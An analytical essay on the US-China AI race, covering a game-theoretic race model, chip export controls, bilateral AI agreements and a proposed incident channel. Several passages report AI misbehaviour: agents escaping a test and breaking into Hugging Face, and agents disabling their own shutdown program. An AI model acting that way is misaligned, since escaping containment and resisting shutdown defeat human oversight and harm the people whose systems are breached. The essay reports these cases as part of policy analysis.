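With D = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, even though the leader is just as far ahead.

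Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same e, which measures how much a team minds losing, but only the follower's e appears in this calculation. If the model is right, how careful a leading American team can be depends on how much China minds losing. Whether China is racing therefore matters even to someone who worries only about American models.

The model also has a surprising result about information. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

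| What the teams know | e = 0.4 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 52% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 35% | 67% |

These figures describe a hypothetical race and don't measure how likely a real disaster is. But in the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting a corner would decide the race. This slightly complicates the case for more testing, since every published benchmark helps each country see how close the other is. However, the model leaves out the benefit of discovering dangers through testing, so it is a poor argument for testing less.

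### What the model leaves out

The model has only one prize, and some politicians talk as if this were true of AI. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. So far, though, the market has rewarded more than one company. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions, and Z.ai attracts users despite being months behind them. A company that can do well in second place minds losing less, so e is lower and the leader can be more careful.

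The model also leaves out regulation. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a government regulator. The effect depends on whom the regulator covers. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.4 again, if American law requires the American leader to have a safety of at least 0.6, the Chinese follower can win with a safety just under 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 that the race produces with no law. If the law requires 0.8, the follower wins with a safety just under 0.6, which is better than with no law. So in this model, a mild rule that binds only one side can make a disaster more likely, while a strict one makes it less likely even though the regulated side loses.

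The regulated company would still be worse off. Its expected payoff falls from 0.5 without the law to about 0.36 under the strict version, because it minds losing to China. That may help explain why arguments about China are so effective against American regulation, even when it would reduce the total risk.

In the model, a disaster also hurts everyone equally. Real accidents can be much smaller and mainly hurt the company responsible, which might lose its customers or, in China, its home market. This gives a company a reason for caution that the model omits. Some safety work also makes a product easier to sell, which helps explain why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

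Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's AI, so in their model the follower's precautions stop mattering once the race is over. This is the model's most important omission for China, because a Chinese company that reaches a dangerous capability six months late may still publish the weights.

### Does the side slightly behind take the greatest risks?

In the model, when both teams know who is ahead, the follower's threat to cut corners forces the leader to be less careful. In the first example, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the follower needs a safety of about 0.3 to keep up the threat. The follower is less careful than the leader but still loses, so the model supports only part of the common claim that the side slightly behind takes the greatest risks because it can still win if it hurries.

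When each of two teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The weaker team then takes the greater risk, however far behind it is.

Chinese developers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 gives the claim some support. DeepSeek released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only 11 days after announcing it. Western companies that are behind have a similar record, with Meta, xAI and Mistral all scoring well below the three American leaders in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Developers that are behind seem to have weaker safety practices, whichever country they are in.

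But several Chinese companies became more cautious as they caught up, whereas the claim implies that they should have become more reckless. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek published a policy on when it would withhold weights, although it took the page down within a day. Fear of regulators or the break-in at Hugging Face may explain both decisions. If so, those pressures were stronger than the pressure to catch up, at least on hacking.

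The worst accidents of 2026 also happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were ahead. The evidence therefore best supports a fairly modest version of the claim, that developers that are behind test less and disclose less. This may be because they are hurrying, but they also have less money, and some probably believe their models are too weak to be dangerous.

### Is China racing?

Some researchers think the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. Kyle Chan's contrast between American interest in superintelligence and Chinese interest in practical uses fits this view. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to win such a race. He worried that talk of a race could help start one.

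Public statements from both governments fit this view. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the race in November, "We must stay ahead." The day before, Xi Jinping had told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But such statements are easy to make, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the one ahead to slow down.

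China's chip purchases suggest that Beijing is putting chip independence ahead of rapid AI development. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under American licences. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would presumably want every chip it could get. Bessent isn't neutral, though, because weak Chinese demand makes American policy look less risky. The licence terms may also have put buyers off.

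Chinese companies act more as if they are in a race than the government does. Several, including DeepSeek, aim to build artificial general intelligence, and Chinese firms make an effort to get computing power from abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

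Some Chinese companies are probably racing, while the state is pursuing something slower and broader. This could change quickly. If Chinese leaders came to believe Trump's claim that the winner takes everything, they could direct far more chips and money to a single company.

Much of the pressure on American developers would remain even if China dropped out, because they also compete with each other. In the model, when e = 1 and the teams know each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Anthropic loses customers to OpenAI far more often than to Moonshot, but competition with China is an easier reason to give politicians for not slowing down.

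### Chip controls as a test

American export controls on AI chips are meant to keep China behind. In the model, they raise D, which lets the leader be more careful, but they may also raise e by convincing China that the United States would use its lead against it. The leader's safety improves only if D grows by a larger proportion than e. If controls increase D from 0.2 to 0.3 and e rises from 0.4 to 0.5, safety improves from 0.5 to 0.6. If e instead doubles to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.38.

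The latest controls came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They are meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

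Renting and smuggling make up nearly 40 percent of the computing power in the Institute for Progress forecast. If China's computing power would otherwise double every year (a rate assumed for illustration), a complete US cutoff of both sources would put China about nine months further behind. The real delay would be shorter, since some shipments would get through and Chinese factories would make up part of the loss.

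Delaying access to computing power also doesn't necessarily delay dangerous capabilities by the same amount. Z.ai greatly improved its models' hacking skills between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without training a new base model. Chip controls are therefore most effective against dangers that require enormous training runs, which might include an AI capable of escaping human control, and much less effective against skills that a company can add to an existing model with little computing power.

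The controls also have side effects. By making chips scarce, they give companies more reason to publish their weights and may leave them with less computing power for safety tests. A company that expects the controls to cut off its rented servers could also rush to finish training before that happens. This last effect is plausible but the least well documented of the three.

So far the controls haven't ended cooperation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient and still had "many options". Mixed signals from Washington may partly explain China's response. In an interview during the week of the Shenzhen summit, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China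 its more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

On balance, the controls probably give defenders some extra time, and a few months are valuable when they have software to repair. But the controls also strengthen the incentive to publish weights. For biological weapons, the harm from this could outweigh the benefit of the delay, because defences take much longer than a few months to prepare.

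### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | What happened | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| September 2026 | The governments held a first AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions | What counts as involvement |
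| 27 November 2026 | Date set for the next AI dialogue | Whether it took place and what it produced |

The nuclear agreement is the most precise of these, though it covers only the final decision. The Shenzhen understanding would apply to many more military operations but is vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a person would have to confirm each strike. With a swarm of drones, requiring approval only for the whole operation would leave almost every individual decision to a machine.

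The two sides might not describe the understanding the same way. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Udinmwen (2026) also notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

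Both governments have at least put the September agreement in writing. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council, though only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The first dialogue was part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Both are senior enough to get their presidents' attention, but neither runs an army or a body that tests AI models.

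The next exchange was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful, particularly for China, which has no close equivalent of the American and British testing institutes. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 wrote that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the dialogue. It is unclear whether they met that day, and no result was publicly known by early December.

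### What would the incident channel do?

If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese electricity company's computers, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might well assume that the American government was behind it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack.

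A direct channel would help if the American government knew what had happened. In the real case, OpenAI didn't notice the break-in at Hugging Face until days after it ended, so American officials would have had nothing to report for the first week. Chinese officials would also have to believe them, even though a government that had ordered a real attack could use the same channel to blame a runaway agent.

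Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that much depends on whether the text defines an incident and who answers the phone at each end. A stolen model and a market crash could both count as incidents, but they would require different people on the call.

The channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it wouldn't make the accident less likely. To reduce that likelihood, the two countries would have to change how the race works. If both enforced a minimum safety of 0.8 in the example with D = 0.2, the follower could no longer win by neglecting safety, and the leader could choose almost complete safety. This is a much better result than a rule that binds only one side would produce. But each country would have to check that the other's companies comply, and neither has agreed to allow this.

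Kyle Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. But he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks. If so, further Chinese progress could make talks both more urgent and harder to hold.

Researchers in both countries fear a "Chernobyl moment", an AI disaster bad enough to force governments to act. According to VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects military AI to make deadly mistakes repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because governments took just five months to adopt a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents but did so only after the Chernobyl explosion. China and the United States have agreed on an AI channel before a comparable disaster, but they still have to make it work.

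### Do safety warnings serve American companies?

Chinese critics complain that American warnings about AI safety protect American companies from competition. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry objected when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the suspicion is reasonable.

American officials sometimes make their warnings sound more like industrial policy than safety advice by ignoring American accidents and urging American companies to go faster. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Anthropic, Chinese state hackers used Claude for their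 espionage campaign in 2025.

But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Yao Shunyu of Tencent has also warned about models' hacking skills, and he has no reason to help Anthropic sell Claude. Fangcun AI in Beijing has found agents running on a DeepSeek model disabling their own shutdown program. Chinese officials don't have to trust Amodei's motives to take these findings seriously.

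It is fairer to judge a proposal by whether it would also bind the company or country making it. Amodei's call for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would cover Anthropic's own. US chip controls bind only China, so Beijing can reasonably see them as a way to gain a competitive advantage, even if they also reduce some risks. By the same test, Chinese officials would be more convincing about keeping AI under human control if they required Moonshot and DeepSeek to show, before publishing a model's weights, that the model could not help someone make a biological weapon.
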